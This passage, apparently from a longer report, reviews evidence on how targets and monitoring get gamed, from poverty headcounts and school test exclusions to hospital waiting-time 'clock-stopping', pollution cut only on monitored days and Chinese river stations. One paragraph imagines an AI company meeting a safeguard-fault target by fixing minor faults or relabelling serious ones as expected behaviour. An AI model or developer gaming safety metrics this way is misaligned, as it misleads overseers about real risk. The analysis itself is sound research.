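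He adds that halving the poverty rate is hardest in places where most people are far below the line. In his simulation, a 1% rise in average income cuts the poverty rate by about 0.5% in the poorest countries and by 4% in the richest ones he considers. He also imagines Latin America cutting its poverty rate from 10% to 5% while Africa cuts its rate from 50% to 35%. Latin America meets the target and Africa misses it, even though the share of the population that escaped poverty is three times as large in Africa. A donor who wanted to support as many successful countries as possible would therefore have reason to avoid the poorest ones.

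### Did governments favour the near-poor?

Bourguignon and Fields proved what a planner would do if the planner wanted only a low headcount and could direct money at will. Their proof doesn't show whether governments behaved this way under the Millennium Development Goals. CROP's *Poverty & the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs)* (2013), a brief from an academic poverty research programme, co-written by Pogge, says that a simple poor/non-poor measure encourages policymakers to favour people just below the line, but it gives no example of a government that did so.

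According to the brief, the number of people living on less than $1.25 a day fell by 32.5% between 1990 and 2008, while the number living on less than $2.50 fell by only 5.3%. The number between the two lines must therefore have grown. Governments could have concentrated on people just under the lower line, but incomes could equally have risen modestly across the board. CROP attributes most of the decline in extreme poverty to growth in China, under policies that predated the goals.

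Vandemoortele reports that in most countries the poorest fifth of the population gained little from national progress. Among countries with suitable data on child mortality, inequality between richer and poorer families grew in three for every one where it fell. These findings are consistent with neglect of the worst-off. But inequality can grow for many reasons, and the findings don't connect it to a decision to help people near a poverty line.

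It is also doubtful that many governments could have acted on the incentive precisely. The planner in the model knows every income, but Vandemoortele quotes a World Bank statement that 78 of 149 developing countries lacked adequate data even to follow their poverty trends. A government without such data would struggle to identify the households just below the line. The incentive is well established in theory, but these sources offer only weak, indirect evidence that it changed policy.

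### Pupils near the pass mark

Schools are a better place to look for the effect, because teachers know their pupils' past scores and decide every day whom to help. The No Child Left Behind Act, a US federal law that took effect in 2002, judged schools by the number of pupils who reached a "proficient" score on a test. That number did not rise when a very weak pupil improved but still fell short, or when a pupil already well above the mark improved further.

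Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, examined the effect in Chicago, where the school district had introduced its own similar scheme in 1996. They took pupils whose test results could count against their school and compared them with earlier pupils who had similar past scores and took the same test when less depended on it.

After both reforms, pupils in the middle of the range made gains in reading and maths that Neal and Schanzenbach call "noteworthy", while the weakest pupils made no such gains. The pass mark varied between grades and years, and the results suggest that teachers shifted attention towards pupils near whichever mark applied. New textbooks or better lessons might have suited average pupils more than weak ones, but that would not explain why the gains would follow the pass mark.

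The evidence points to neglect, as the multitask model would predict, but not necessarily to displacement. The weakest pupils did not share in the improvement, which is different from losing ground because of it. Other research on school accountability has mixed findings on which pupils gain, partly because some states set a pass mark that most pupils could reach and others set one that few could. When the pass mark is low, the weakest pupils are close to it, so a school that wants more passes has good reason to help them.

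### Pupils removed from the test

A school can also raise its pass rate by keeping weak pupils out of the test. Vasquez Heilig and Darling-Hammond (2008), in *Accountability Texas-style*, found that elementary schools disproportionately excluded low achievers from the state test used to rate the schools. Some of the excluded pupils had exemptions for special education or limited English, and others had no recorded score. The schools' gains on the state test did not show up on the Stanford Achievement Test, a separate low-stakes exam.

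In high schools, the important test came in 10th grade. Vasquez Heilig and Darling-Hammond found that 10th-grade scores and school ratings rose where more pupils repeated 9th grade or disappeared from school. A school that was getting stricter for other reasons might show the same association, but it is also what we would expect if schools were holding weak pupils back from the tested grade.

A draft paper by Choi comes closer to establishing cause and effect. It uses records for all pupils in Texas public schools between 1994 and 2019, linked to their later employment. When Texas began counting special-education pupils' test results in school ratings, schools responded by exempting more of these pupils from the test, mostly those with low past scores. Choi estimated the effect using difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group affected by a rule with the change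 in an unaffected group. The exempted pupils graduated from high school at lower rates and had less employment as adults.

If the estimate is right, this is displacement in the strict sense, because the rating system caused schools to move pupils out of the count, and those pupils were worse off years later in outcomes the rating did not cover. The state's attempt to widen the rating's coverage gave schools a reason to narrow it again. The pass rate alone would not have shown the exemptions or the lost jobs.

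Education Next's *When Does Accountability Work?* summarises studies from Texas and elsewhere in which some schools held back low performers, classified them as eligible for special education or encouraged them to drop out. It also reports that scores on high-stakes tests often improve dramatically, while scores on low-stakes tests of similar content improve slightly or not at all. The low-stakes test is useful as a second estimate that does not depend on the system being judged. A gap between the two tests could come from exclusion, from teaching to the format of one exam, or from pupils making less effort when nothing depends on the result, so the gap alone does not identify the cause.

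### Why the remaining cases become more severe on average

When cases near the line take fewer resources to resolve, a target for the number remaining pushes effort towards them. The cases left over are then worse on average than the original group. In the example with a budget of 3, the planner lifts two people over the line, leaving only the person with an income of 2. The average shortfall among the poor rises from 3.7 to 8.

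The average shortfall can rise without anyone becoming poorer. Here the poorest person is exactly as poor as before, and the total shortfall has fallen from 11 to 8. When the planner takes 1 from the poorest person, the average also rises, to 5.5, but that person is worse off and the total has not fallen. An auditor can only tell the two situations apart by checking the total shortfall or following the worst cases individually.

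Starting with the easy cases is a problem when the hard cases are more harmful, but it can also be the right policy. If every case does equal damage, an organisation prevents the most harm by first resolving those that take the least work. If the worst cases are quick to fix, as when an engineer can cancel a leaked password in a minute, the target doesn't delay them.

Suppose an AI company has 100 known faults in its safeguards and a target of no more than 20 open at the end of the quarter. Eighty of the faults are minor, with a severity weight of 1, and take a day each to fix. The other twenty are serious, with a weight of 20, and take ten days each. The team has 80 working days. If it fixes all the minor faults, it meets the target, and the total weight of open faults falls from 480 to 400. If it instead fixes eight of the serious faults, the total weight falls to 320, but 92 faults are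 still open and the team misses its target.

The team could also relabel some serious faults as expected behaviour so that they aren't counted, much as the Texas schools exempted pupils from the test.

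## Harm moved outside the counted service: hospital waiting-time targets

Some English hospitals under waiting-time targets made patients wait where the time was not counted, much as some Texas schools kept weak pupils out of the test. But the targets also shortened many waits, and the best available estimate is that one of the targets prevented thousands of deaths a year.

### Star ratings and the gains that followed

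From 2001 the Department of Health published a yearly star rating for each organisation in England's National Health Service (NHS). Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, explain that each rating condensed about 50 targets into a single score. Managers of low-scoring organisations risked public embarrassment and the sack, so Bevan and Hood call the system one of "targets and terror". Several of the most prominent targets concerned waiting:

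- Emergency departments had to deal with a rising share of their patients within four hours.
- Ambulance services had to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes.
- Hospitals had to have nobody waiting longer than a set limit for planned inpatient treatment. According to Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, the limit fell in steps from 18 months in March 2001 to 6 months in December 2005.

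The reported results were impressive. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% between April and June 2004, although more people were using these departments. Before the ratings, some ambulance services reached only 40% of the most urgent cases within eight minutes, but by early 2003 even the worst reached nearly 70%. In March 2003, England reported almost nobody waiting more than a year for planned admission, compared with 10% of those on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings.

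### Patients who waited where no clock ran

The four-hour target measured waiting time from when a patient entered the emergency department. Bevan and Hood report that some hospitals therefore made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. These patients waited longer than the records showed. The queuing ambulances also couldn't answer other calls, so seriously ill people elsewhere may have waited longer for help, and no emergency department's figures would have included that delay. Bevan and Hood cite a newspaper report of one death after such a delay but give no estimate of how many people these delays harmed.

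The harm is much clearer at the eye service of one major acute hospital. It had a target for new outpatient appointments but none for follow-ups, and it met the target by cancelling and delaying follow-ups. Staff filled in clinical incident forms for all patients, whether or not a target covered them. The forms showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years because of the cancellations and delays. Bevan and Hood, who take the case from a parliamentary committee's report, think the true number is probably higher. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of neglect, since only time spent with new patients counted towards the target.

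Some hospitals cancelled operations while the government was measuring emergency waits, according to surveys by the British Medical Association. A separate target required hospitals to find a bed for emergency admissions within 12 hours, and some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. There were also strong allegations that ambulance services moved depots from the countryside to towns, which would help them meet their overall 75% target while rural patients waited longer.

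Some of what Bevan and Hood found was false reporting rather than displacement. In a third of ambulance services, inspectors found evidence that staff had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Auditors found that nine hospital organisations had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. The share of emergency calls that ambulance services classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%. These different counting rules also affected patients, because some people in urgent need got a lower priority than less serious cases classed as life-threatening.

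A hospital could also delay adding a patient to the official waiting list. Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014) quotes a study by Marques and colleagues of English hospital records from 2006 to 2009. Official waits fell drastically, but total waiting time in hospital care did not, because patients with shorter official waits spent longer in a "work-up" period beforehand. Some of that work-up may have been medically useful, but patients were still waiting for treatment during it.

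### The official figure and the patient survey

Official figures for 2004/05 showed that 96% of patients spent less than four hours in an emergency department, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had. If both figures described the same group, 23% of patients stayed four hours or longer, rather than 4%.

The survey and the official figure may not describe the same group of patients. People misjudge how long they waited, those with long waits may be more willing to answer a survey, and a patient who sat in an ambulance outside would reasonably include that time. The National Audit Office also found weaknesses in how hospitals recorded time, and many hospital computer systems were older than the target. The 19-percentage-point gap is therefore a reason to check the official figure, but it isn't an estimate of cheating.

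Patients' survey answers also indicate that waits got shorter, though not as short as the official figures showed. Two years earlier, only 69% had reported a stay of under four hours.

### Four outcomes that look the same

Suppose a minister reads that a hospital has met its targets. Bevan and Hood list four situations that could lie behind the report:

1. The hospital is doing well in everything, including the work that no target covers.
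2. It is doing well on the measured work at the expense of the unmeasured work, like the eye service.
3. Its figures look fine, but what staff do defeats the purpose of the target. Family doctors had a target to see patients within 48 hours, for example, and in many areas patients could not book any further ahead than that.
4. It has missed the target and hidden the fact by manipulating data, like the ambulance services that corrected their times.

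The minister cannot tell these cases apart without knowing what sort of managers run the hospital. Bevan and Hood call managers who volunteer their own failures "saints" and those who neither volunteer nor hide them "honest triers". "Reactive gamers" share the government's aims but will subvert a target to get a better figure if they have reason and opportunity. "Rational maniacs" don't share those aims and falsify data to conceal what they are doing. The mix of managers can also get worse over time, because honest managers learn that honesty lowers their hospital's star rating.

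One hospital can be in several of these situations at once. It might really have shortened most of its waits but still have kept a few patients in ambulances on bad nights. A hospital could also get a top rating while failing at work that wasn't measured. One study that Bevan and Hood cite found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult critical care.

Bevan and Hood can't say how common each situation was. In the investigations they quote, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed a target, but these were partial checks of particular targets. Nobody systematically audited the data, much of which came from the organisations being assessed. Bevan and Hood conclude that the reported improvements were dramatic, but that nobody knows how much of the improvement was genuine.

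### New Zealand's six-hour target

In 2009 New Zealand's government set a similar target, with weaker penalties. Hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of emergency patients within six hours. The health ministry published the results, and the minister informally pressured chief executives whose hospitals did badly.

Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, studied four hospitals in different health districts, which together handled over a quarter of the country's emergency visits. They analysed records of length of stay from 2007 to 2012 and used 68 interviews with staff and managers. The interviewer never asked about gaming, so whatever people said about it they volunteered. In the records, Tenbensel and colleagues looked for three signs:

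- **Rounding.** Among stays recorded as 360 to 369 minutes, about one in ten should be exactly 360. At Hospital 2 the share reached 24% in 2011.
- **A spike before the limit.** They took the percentage of admitted patients who left in the last 15 minutes before six hours and subtracted the average for the 15-minute intervals on either side. If 9% left in that interval, 4% in the one before and 2% in the one after, the spike is 9 − (4 + 2)/2 = 6. By 2012 the spike was around 4 at three hospitals and over 8 at Hospital 1.
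- **Very short stays.** Hospital 4 sent patients referred by family doctors straight to a short-stay ward but still counted them as emergency visits. In 2012, 24% of its emergency patients had a recorded stay of less than 15 minutes.

| | Within six hours, April–June 2009 | Within six hours, October–December 2012 | Spending on the target per visit | Gaming by 2011–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 80.7% | 94.9% | $6.44 | Very high |
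| Hospital 2 | 78.7% | 96.2% | $15.14 | Moderate |
| Hospital 3 | 62.6% | 84.8% | $17.42 | Moderate |
| Hospital 4 | 55.5% | 97.8% | $32.32 | Very high |

Staff at all four hospitals described "clock-stopping", which means recording that a patient has left while the patient is still in the department. Hospitals 1 and 4 gamed most but had little else in common. At Hospital 1, the chief executive put heavy pressure on emergency staff, who had few spare beds and resorted to moving patients into corridors and an assessment unit. At Hospital 4, senior managers planned hospital-wide changes, and gaming grew after a new department with a short-stay ward opened in 2011. At Hospital 3, the only one that clearly missed the target, managers pressed less hard and some clinicians refused to falsify times.

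A spike is ambiguous, because a hospital that works hard to finish with patients before six hours will also produce one. The very short stays may have mattered less than they appear to: if 24% of Hospital 4's patients in late 2012 had such stays, leaving them all out would lower its result only from 97.8% to about 97.1%. Some of those patients might have stayed over six hours, though, if the emergency department had treated them itself. Tenbensel and colleagues also did not measure injuries. One member of staff at Hospital 2 called clock-stopping "quite unsafe", which is plausible, since ward staff who think a patient has left may stop looking after them.

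The most useful finding is probably that patients moved through the hospitals faster within the first 18 months, before gaming intensified. Gaming was more common the closer a hospital got to 95%. In *Beyond Targets*, a reply to the study, Hamblin and Shuker (2020) see the same sequence in Britain, where real improvement came first and embellishment later. They also note that New Zealand's hospitals gamed the target without the threats that English managers faced. Tenbensel and colleagues blame the lack of any independent check on the recorded times. Hamblin and Shuker agree that checks help, but warn that they cost money and don't repair the loss of trust between hospitals and government.

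### England compared with Scotland

Documented cases of gaming can't show whether patients as a whole were better or worse off. Propper and colleagues tried to answer that for planned treatment by comparing England with Scotland. The two countries had a common health policy until 1999, when Scotland gained control of its own health service and chose not to adopt the English regime. The researchers compared changes in the two countries between 1997/98 and 2003/04, leaving out the year of transition.

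They estimate that the targets cut the average wait by 13 days and the 90th-percentile wait, which only a tenth of patients exceeded, by 55 days. Short waits rose by about a day. English hospitals also admitted 11% more planned patients than they otherwise would have, and emergency admissions did not fall. Deaths within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, from a base of around 1.7%, and deaths after heart attacks fell by 2.1 points, from a base of around 15.8%.

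Much of the 13-day difference comes from waits getting longer in Scotland rather than shorter in England. The estimate therefore assumes that English waits would also have lengthened without targets. Propper and colleagues think they would have, and point out that waits in Wales and Northern Ireland followed a similar path to Scotland's.

They then compared English hospitals by the share of waiting patients who would pass the limit unless treated in the next three months. A hospital under heavy pressure (at the 90th percentile) admitted about 400 more patients a quarter than one under light pressure (at the 10th). It also removed 180 more people from the list and suspended 70 more, whose time off the list didn't count as waiting. Death rates were no higher under pressure, so Propper and colleagues conclude that the removals and suspensions were either sensible housekeeping or too few to affect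 outcomes overall.

They acknowledge a gap in that argument. Their quality measures cover patients whom hospitals treated, but someone removed from the list may never have received hospital treatment. They also measure waiting time from the decision to admit, so they would miss the longer work-up that Marques and colleagues found a few years later. However, English hospitals added about 8% more patients to their lists, which we would not expect if they were holding people back on a large scale.

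Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, used data from all 155 hospital organisations in England between 2003 and 2006 to test whether the four-hour emergency target led hospitals to game it or to put less effort into work it didn't measure. They found large improvements in waiting times and no evidence of any of the harmful side effects that critics had proposed. These findings are hard to reconcile with severe distortion everywhere, but easier to reconcile with Bevan and Hood's evidence, which came from particular inspections, surveys and hospitals.

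### Deaths under the four-hour target

The strongest evidence for the targets is about deaths. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, had no records from before the four-hour target and no region without it, so they used the target's own effect on the data. Their method, called bunching, has four steps:

1. They plotted time spent in the emergency department for 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013. There was a large spike just before four hours.
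2. They fitted a smooth curve to the stays shorter than three hours or longer than about six hours and forty minutes, and used it to estimate how the stays in between would have looked without the limit.
3. Comparing this curve with the real data, they estimated that affected patients left 21 minutes earlier, a cut of 8%. Patients whom the target moved from after the four-hour mark to before it left 59 minutes earlier on average.
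4. They did the same for deaths. Because the target changes which patients leave just before four hours, they first calculated the death rate to expect from that new mix of patients. The actual rate within 30 days was 14% lower.

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), the published version, reports the same 21-minute reduction in waits and 14% reduction in deaths. After a year the reduction in deaths was smaller, at about 3%, largely because more patients die, from whatever cause, over a longer period. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* reports this as a fall in one-year mortality from 9% to 8.7% among affected patients, or around 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13.

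The method's two main assumptions are that hospitals did not take staff away from patients who would leave within three hours anyway, and that staff did not hurry along patients who were already more likely to survive. Gruber and colleagues checked the first by comparing busy and quiet periods, and found that hospitals gave patients of different severity the same relative priority in both. For the second, they showed that the hurried patients were close in age to the others who would have stayed past four hours. They also checked the final digits of the recorded times for signs of falsification, which seemed to affect less than 1% of records.

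The target distorted medical decisions. Doctors admitted extra patients to wards to end their measured waits, and these patients received so little treatment that Gruber and colleagues regard the admissions as placeholders. The government's payments to hospitals for inpatients rose by about 5% as a result. Yet deaths fell most among the patient groups whose waits fell most, not among those with the most extra admissions. This comparison doesn't prove cause, according to a summary on VoxEU, but it fits with other evidence that long waits are dangerous. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* describes an observational study of more than 5 million patients in England, which linked delays of six to eight hours to one extra death for every 82 patients delayed.

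These estimates don't account for ambulances queuing outside hospitals. The recorded stay begins when the patient enters the department, and a person who died at home while an ambulance waited outside a hospital would not be in the emergency records. Any such deaths should be subtracted from the 15,000, though nothing in Bevan and Hood's evidence suggests a number near that size.

### Why the eye service could do harm unnoticed

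In an emergency department, the wait that the target counts is itself dangerous, so shortening it helps patients even if managers care only about the figure. The eye service's target counted only the wait for a first appointment. Delay was most likely to hurt returning patients, who needed the same appointment slots but had no target. The service could therefore meet its target immediately by giving their slots to new patients.

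Money probably matters as well. Propper and colleagues suggest that their results were so favourable partly because the government announced the targets years ahead and gave hospitals more resources at the same time. A clinic with extra staff can see more new patients without cancelling anyone's appointment.

None of the favourable studies would have detected what happened at the eye service. Gruber and colleagues counted deaths among emergency patients, and Propper and colleagues counted deaths among people admitted to hospital. The 25 patients lost their sight while waiting for outpatient appointments. An average for the eye clinic itself could also mislead. If 10,000 new patients are seen a month sooner and 25 returning patients go blind, the average wait for new patients falls by a month, and the rate of sight loss across the whole clinic rises by at most a quarter of a percentage point.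 The harm would be clear only in a separate figure for returning patients.

Bevan and Hood mention anecdotal evidence that surgeons whose death rates are published become reluctant to operate on high-risk patients, who often have the most to gain. With a death rate of about 2%, one extra death makes a surgeon's results for the year look much worse. A surgeon who turned high-risk patients away would lower the death rate among treated patients, and any who died at home would not count against the hospital.

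## Harm moved to unwatched times and places: pollution and deforestation

Researchers who studied hospital targets had few records of patients the targets did not cover. Air pollution and deforestation are easier to check, because satellites pass over an area whether or not the official monitor is running. Like the low-stakes tests in Texas schools, satellite data can serve as an independent check on the official measure. Studies using such checks have found places where conditions were worse than the official readings indicated. In some of these places, though, polluters had cleaned up only where and when somebody was measuring, without moving the harm elsewhere.

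### One monitored day in six

Under the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits particles in outdoor air, and state and local governments run the monitors that show whether each county meets those limits. Many of these monitors collect particles on a filter, which a technician must fetch and send to a laboratory. To save money, the EPA lets some sites sample only every third or sixth day. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, puts the yearly cost of a site at about $21,000 for sampling every six days and $41,000 for daily sampling. Between 2001 and 2013, 42% of particle monitors sampled every sixth day. The EPA published the coming year's sampling dates on its website, and they were the same across the country.

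When a county breaks the limits, its factories face more inspections and larger fines, new plants must install the cleanest technology regardless of cost, and the EPA can block highway funding. During the years Zou studied, a county's three-year average for fine particles had to stay below 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and only the sampled days counted toward that average.

Suppose a county's air normally contains 15.5 micrograms. If local firms and drivers cut pollution by 7% only on the one monitored day in six, the monitor records 14.4 and the county passes, even though the average over all six days is 15.3, which is still over the limit. Cutting pollution by 7% every day would have taken six times the effort. A county at 8 micrograms has no reason to do this because it already meets the limit.

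### What the satellite showed

Zou tested whether this happens in four steps:

1. He took readings from a NASA satellite that measures how much sunlight the particles in a column of air block. It passes over each area at about 10:30 every morning, and the readings cover squares of ten kilometres by ten.
2. He matched these readings to 1,193 one-in-six sites in 563 counties. Pollution was flat across the five unmonitored days and dropped on the monitored day. On average it was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. Adjusting for weather, season and day of the week made no difference.
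3. He repeated the comparison where nobody had a reason to respond to the schedule. He found no gap around sites that took samples every day. There was also none around more than 800 sites that measured other hazardous pollutants, mostly on the same one-in-six schedule, but with no legal limit to enforce.
4. He looked at 490 one-in-six sites that had closed. While these sites were running, the gap was about 2.1%. After they closed, it disappeared.

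The last step matters because the places in the third step might differ from the one-in-six sites in other ways. For example, areas with daily monitors tend to be more polluted. When a site closes, the monitor is removed but the place, the satellite and the calendar stay the same. If the gap had come from a quirk in the satellite data or a local activity with a six-day rhythm, it should have continued after the site closed.

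The closures also show which days changed. Zou compared the closed sites with others in the same state that stayed open. After a closure, pollution rose on what would have been monitored days and hardly changed on the rest. Polluters therefore seem to have cut emissions on monitored days without making up for it later in the week, so this was not displacement in the strict sense. The air was probably a little cleaner with the monitor than without it. The trouble was that regulators treated the monitored days as typical of all the others. (This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. Pollution over all days rose by 0.87% after a closure, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance.)

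The gap averaged 1.6% but varied widely. It was over 7% when a county's fine-particle level had been above 15 micrograms the month before, and there was no gap when the level had been far below that. Factories don't usually see last month's readings, but local air agencies do, so Zou looked for signs that the agencies were involved. When they expect bad air, many agencies issue public alerts and ask people to drive less and save energy. In records from 346 areas, an agency was about 10% more likely to issue an alert on a monitored day. That difference accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 alerts, so alerts are unlikely to explain most of the gap. The areas with the largest gaps also tended to have many manufacturers of wood products, a polluting industry that often runs below capacity and can choose when to produce. This correlation doesn't show that any factory timed its production to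 the monitoring schedule.

At sites monitored every third day, the gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days was under 0.3% and not statistically significant. Zou did find a response to the monitoring schedule at the subset of these sites that were far from any daily monitor.

### The Inspector General's evaluation

The EPA Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, later examined the same question with newer data. Its *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) covered 1,187 fine-particle sites between 2014 and 2020. For its second measure, it used modelled pollution levels that combine satellite readings, weather data and ground-monitor readings. It also found gaps, but at different sites.

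| Type of site | Extra pollution on unmonitored days, Zou (2001–2013) | Extra pollution when the site was offline, Inspector General (2014–2020) |
|---|---|---|
| One day in six | 1.6% | Inconclusive |
| One day in three | Under 0.3%, not significant | About 9% |
| Every day | None | About 4% |

The two studies tested different things at daily sites. Zou used these sites as a check, testing whether their air got worse on days when a one-in-six monitor would have been off. The Inspector General tested whether it got worse when the daily monitor itself had stopped, for repair or any other reason. The results for one-in-three sites are harder to reconcile. The studies cover different periods and use different second measures.

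The Inspector General's office also tested 877 sites individually. Of the 423 that had run on an intermittent schedule, 151 (35.7%) had significantly worse air on average when they were offline and 17 had significantly better air, a difference too large for chance to explain. Of the 609 that had run daily, 22 had worse air when offline and 24 had better air, which gives no sign that daily sites generally go offline when the air is worse, although individual sites might. The largest gap was at a site in California, where the modelled level was 13.49 micrograms higher when the monitor was off.

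Gaps of this size can decide whether a county is within the law, especially since the EPA lowered the annual limit to 9 micrograms in 2024. Of the 173 sites where the air is worse when the monitor is offline, 31 would go from passing to failing if the readings accounted for the gap.

The 4% and 9% figures warrant caution because they come from a simple comparison that doesn't adjust for weather or local industry, and the office did not remove wildfires or other exceptional events. The second measure is also less independent than Zou's, because the model draws on ground monitors. Intermittent sites share a national calendar, so the model has more ground readings on scheduled days, which could by itself create a difference between those days and the rest. The EPA said its own analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share those analyses with the Inspector General.

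The office wrote that its results "do not indicate malicious behavior at any specific site". Industry representatives had told the EPA that timing production to the monitors would not be worth the money. But the report describes one company that, according to a news organisation, adjusted its emissions near a monitor using pollution readings that the state of Texas supplied every five minutes. Oklahoma gave the same company similar access at another plant but withdrew it after receiving an allegation of the same kind.

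The EPA Office of Inspector General recommended that the EPA stop publishing the schedule and limit it to the agencies and laboratories that need it, which the EPA had already begun to do in December 2024. It also recommended regularly screening sites against other pollution data and following up on the suspicious ones. The EPA agreed to build a screening tool for fine particles by the end of January 2026.

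The one-in-six problem is also shrinking because newer monitors record pollution continuously and cost about $22,000 a year to run, compared with $41,000 for the filter type. The share of fine-particle sites on an intermittent schedule fell from 58% in 2014 to 20% in 2023.

### Monitors that stop before bad days

Operators can switch off a continuous monitor, even though it has no published schedule of days off. States may miss up to a quarter of a monitor's scheduled days in each three-month period, and the EPA generally leaves the missing days out of the average. In many states the agency that runs the monitors also forecasts air quality, so it knows which days are likely to have high pollution.

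*What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) begins with a pollution monitor on the roof of a firehouse in Jersey City. In September 2013, officials closed two of the three lanes to a nearby bridge for five days as political revenge. The monitor recorded nothing for 13 days around the resulting traffic jam, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA attributed the gap to an equipment malfunction.

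Because one gap in the data proves little, Mu and colleagues looked for a pattern. They used the local government's pollution alerts as a sign of when it expected bad air. Jersey City had 21 spells of alerts between 2007 and 2014. The monitor normally produced data on 88% of days, but this share fell by about 10 percentage points in the week around an alert, and by almost 29 points on the alert day and the day before. To see whether chance could explain the drop, they moved the 21 alerts to random dates and repeated the calculation 5,000 times. Only 1.4% of these random versions gave a difference as large as the real one.

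They then ran the same test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties. If recording had not changed around alerts at any monitor, about 5% of them, or 68, would still have failed the test by luck. In fact 11.7%, or about 159, failed. The excess came from monitors that recorded less around alerts. Some of the 159 probably failed by luck, but the failures were clustered, with 60% of them in 14 metropolitan areas. In the Phoenix area 23 of 86 monitors failed, whereas Chicago and Philadelphia had many monitors and very few failures. Monitors in counties that already exceeded an air-quality limit were also more likely to fail.

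When Mu and colleagues showed these results to EPA officials, the officials offered a harmless explanation: local agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance to have them ready for the coming pollution. That could explain a gap a few days before an alert, but it is less convincing for Jersey City, where the gap was largest on the alert day and the day before. Mu and colleagues point out that the average will be too low whatever the motive. From nearby monitors, they estimate that fine particles were above 15 micrograms on 23% of the days the flagged monitors missed. Pollution on missed days was higher than on recorded days at the flagged monitors but not at the others.

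They also estimate that each flagged monitor leads to 7.6 avoidable deaths a year. They multiply four numbers to get this figure: the days of very high pollution that the monitor missed, the chance that recording such a day would have put the county in breach, the usual improvement in air quality after a breach, and the effect of cleaner air on deaths. The second number is based only on a correlation, so the estimate is very rough.

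The Inspector General describes an earlier EPA analysis that also suggests the problem is confined to a minority of sites. The analysis found that 79 of 1,343 fine-particle sites and 36 of 1,536 ozone sites had more missing data on high-pollution days, but that the network as a whole did not.

Switching off a monitor reduces the accounting identity's coverage term when the harm rate is highest, without moving any pollution. The identity assumes that harm is equally common in examined and unexamined use. That assumption fails for these monitors, so even an operator who publishes coverage of 88% may be missing much more than 12% of the harm.

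### Upstream and downstream of a water monitor

In China, river monitoring left some places unwatched. The environment ministry set up stations along the major rivers in the 1990s, mainly for scientific purposes, and chose their locations for hydrological reasons such as the depth and speed of the water. From 2003 the central government set targets for the stations' readings and began to link local officials' promotions to them. Because a station measures only the pollution that flows past it, officials had a strong reason to be strict with factories just upstream of a station but little reason to be strict with those just downstream.

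He, Wang and Zhang (2020), in *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, compared factories on either side of water monitoring stations, assuming that factories so close together would otherwise be similar. They measured emissions by chemical oxygen demand, the oxygen needed to break down waste in the water. Polluting firms just upstream emitted over 57% less than those just downstream. They were also over 24% less productive, because money spent on cleaning equipment doesn't increase output. The exact figures depend on the analysis, and slides from an earlier stage of the work, *Environmental Regulation and Firm-Level Productivity* (2018), gave 48% for emissions and 27% for productivity.

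He and colleagues have good evidence that the promotion rules caused the gap:

- The productivity gap appeared only after 2003, and only in polluting industries.
- It came mainly from cities whose leaders had a realistic chance of promotion.
- Upstream firms paid more in emission fees than downstream firms, although they emitted less.
- Only factories within a few kilometres upstream were affected, since waste from further away breaks down before it reaches the station.

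The gap was also larger around automated stations, where readings are harder to falsify. He and colleagues infer that officials had been altering readings at manual stations. If so, automation stopped one kind of gaming but gave officials a stronger reason to concentrate on the firms whose pollution the stations could detect.

This evidence does not show that the targets failed. Average readings at the stations improved by more than 0.6 of a grade, on a six-grade scale, between 2002 and 2007, and national industrial emissions, which include those of downstream factories, began to fall after 2003. He and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to upstream firms cleaning up rather than to dirty firms moving. People just below a station missed out on an improvement, much as the weakest pupils in Chicago did, but that is different from having their neighbours' pollution moved to them.

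### Pollution at provincial borders

*Polluting thy neighbor* (Cai, Chen and Gong, 2016) studies a case closer to displacement. In 2001 China's central government ordered the provinces to reduce pollution. Waste released in the last county before a river leaves a province soon flows into the next province, so a governor has the least reason to cut pollution there.

Cai and colleagues tested this with data on industries in counties along 24 major rivers from 1998 to 2008. They used a triple difference, which extends the difference-in-differences method used for the Texas schools. It compares the change after 2001 in the most downstream counties with the change elsewhere, then checks whether that difference is larger for water-polluting industries than for others. After the order, a province's most downstream county had up to 20% more water-polluting activity than otherwise identical counties.

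In Graham and Wiener's terms this is a risk transfer, because the same kind of harm falls on different people. The 20% is an upper figure, however, and it is relative to other counties, so it could reflect factories opening near the border or closing everywhere else. Only new factories near the border would leave the neighbours worse off than before.

Chen, Kahn and colleagues (2016), in *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China*, found that unevenly strict rules along the Yangtze displaced economic activity upstream instead. This is compatible with the earlier finding, which concerns the last county within each province rather than the river as a whole. Moving upstream can increase the harm, because the waste then flows past more places on its way to the sea. In the earlier formula for moved harm, R × (s × m − 1), m is then above 1, so total harm could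 rise even if some of the activity never reappeared.

Chen and colleagues also report that the rules concentrated on chemical oxygen demand, which gave officials little reason to deal with more harmful pollutants such as petroleum. A river could therefore meet its target while its more dangerous pollution stayed the same.

### Forest clearing that the official map leaves out

PRODES, Brazil's official system for measuring deforestation in the Amazon, uses satellite images to track the clearing of old-growth forest. It leaves out cleared patches smaller than 6.25 hectares and forest that has grown back after an earlier clearing. If officials use a map like this for enforcement, landowners have a reason to clear the kinds of forest it does not record.

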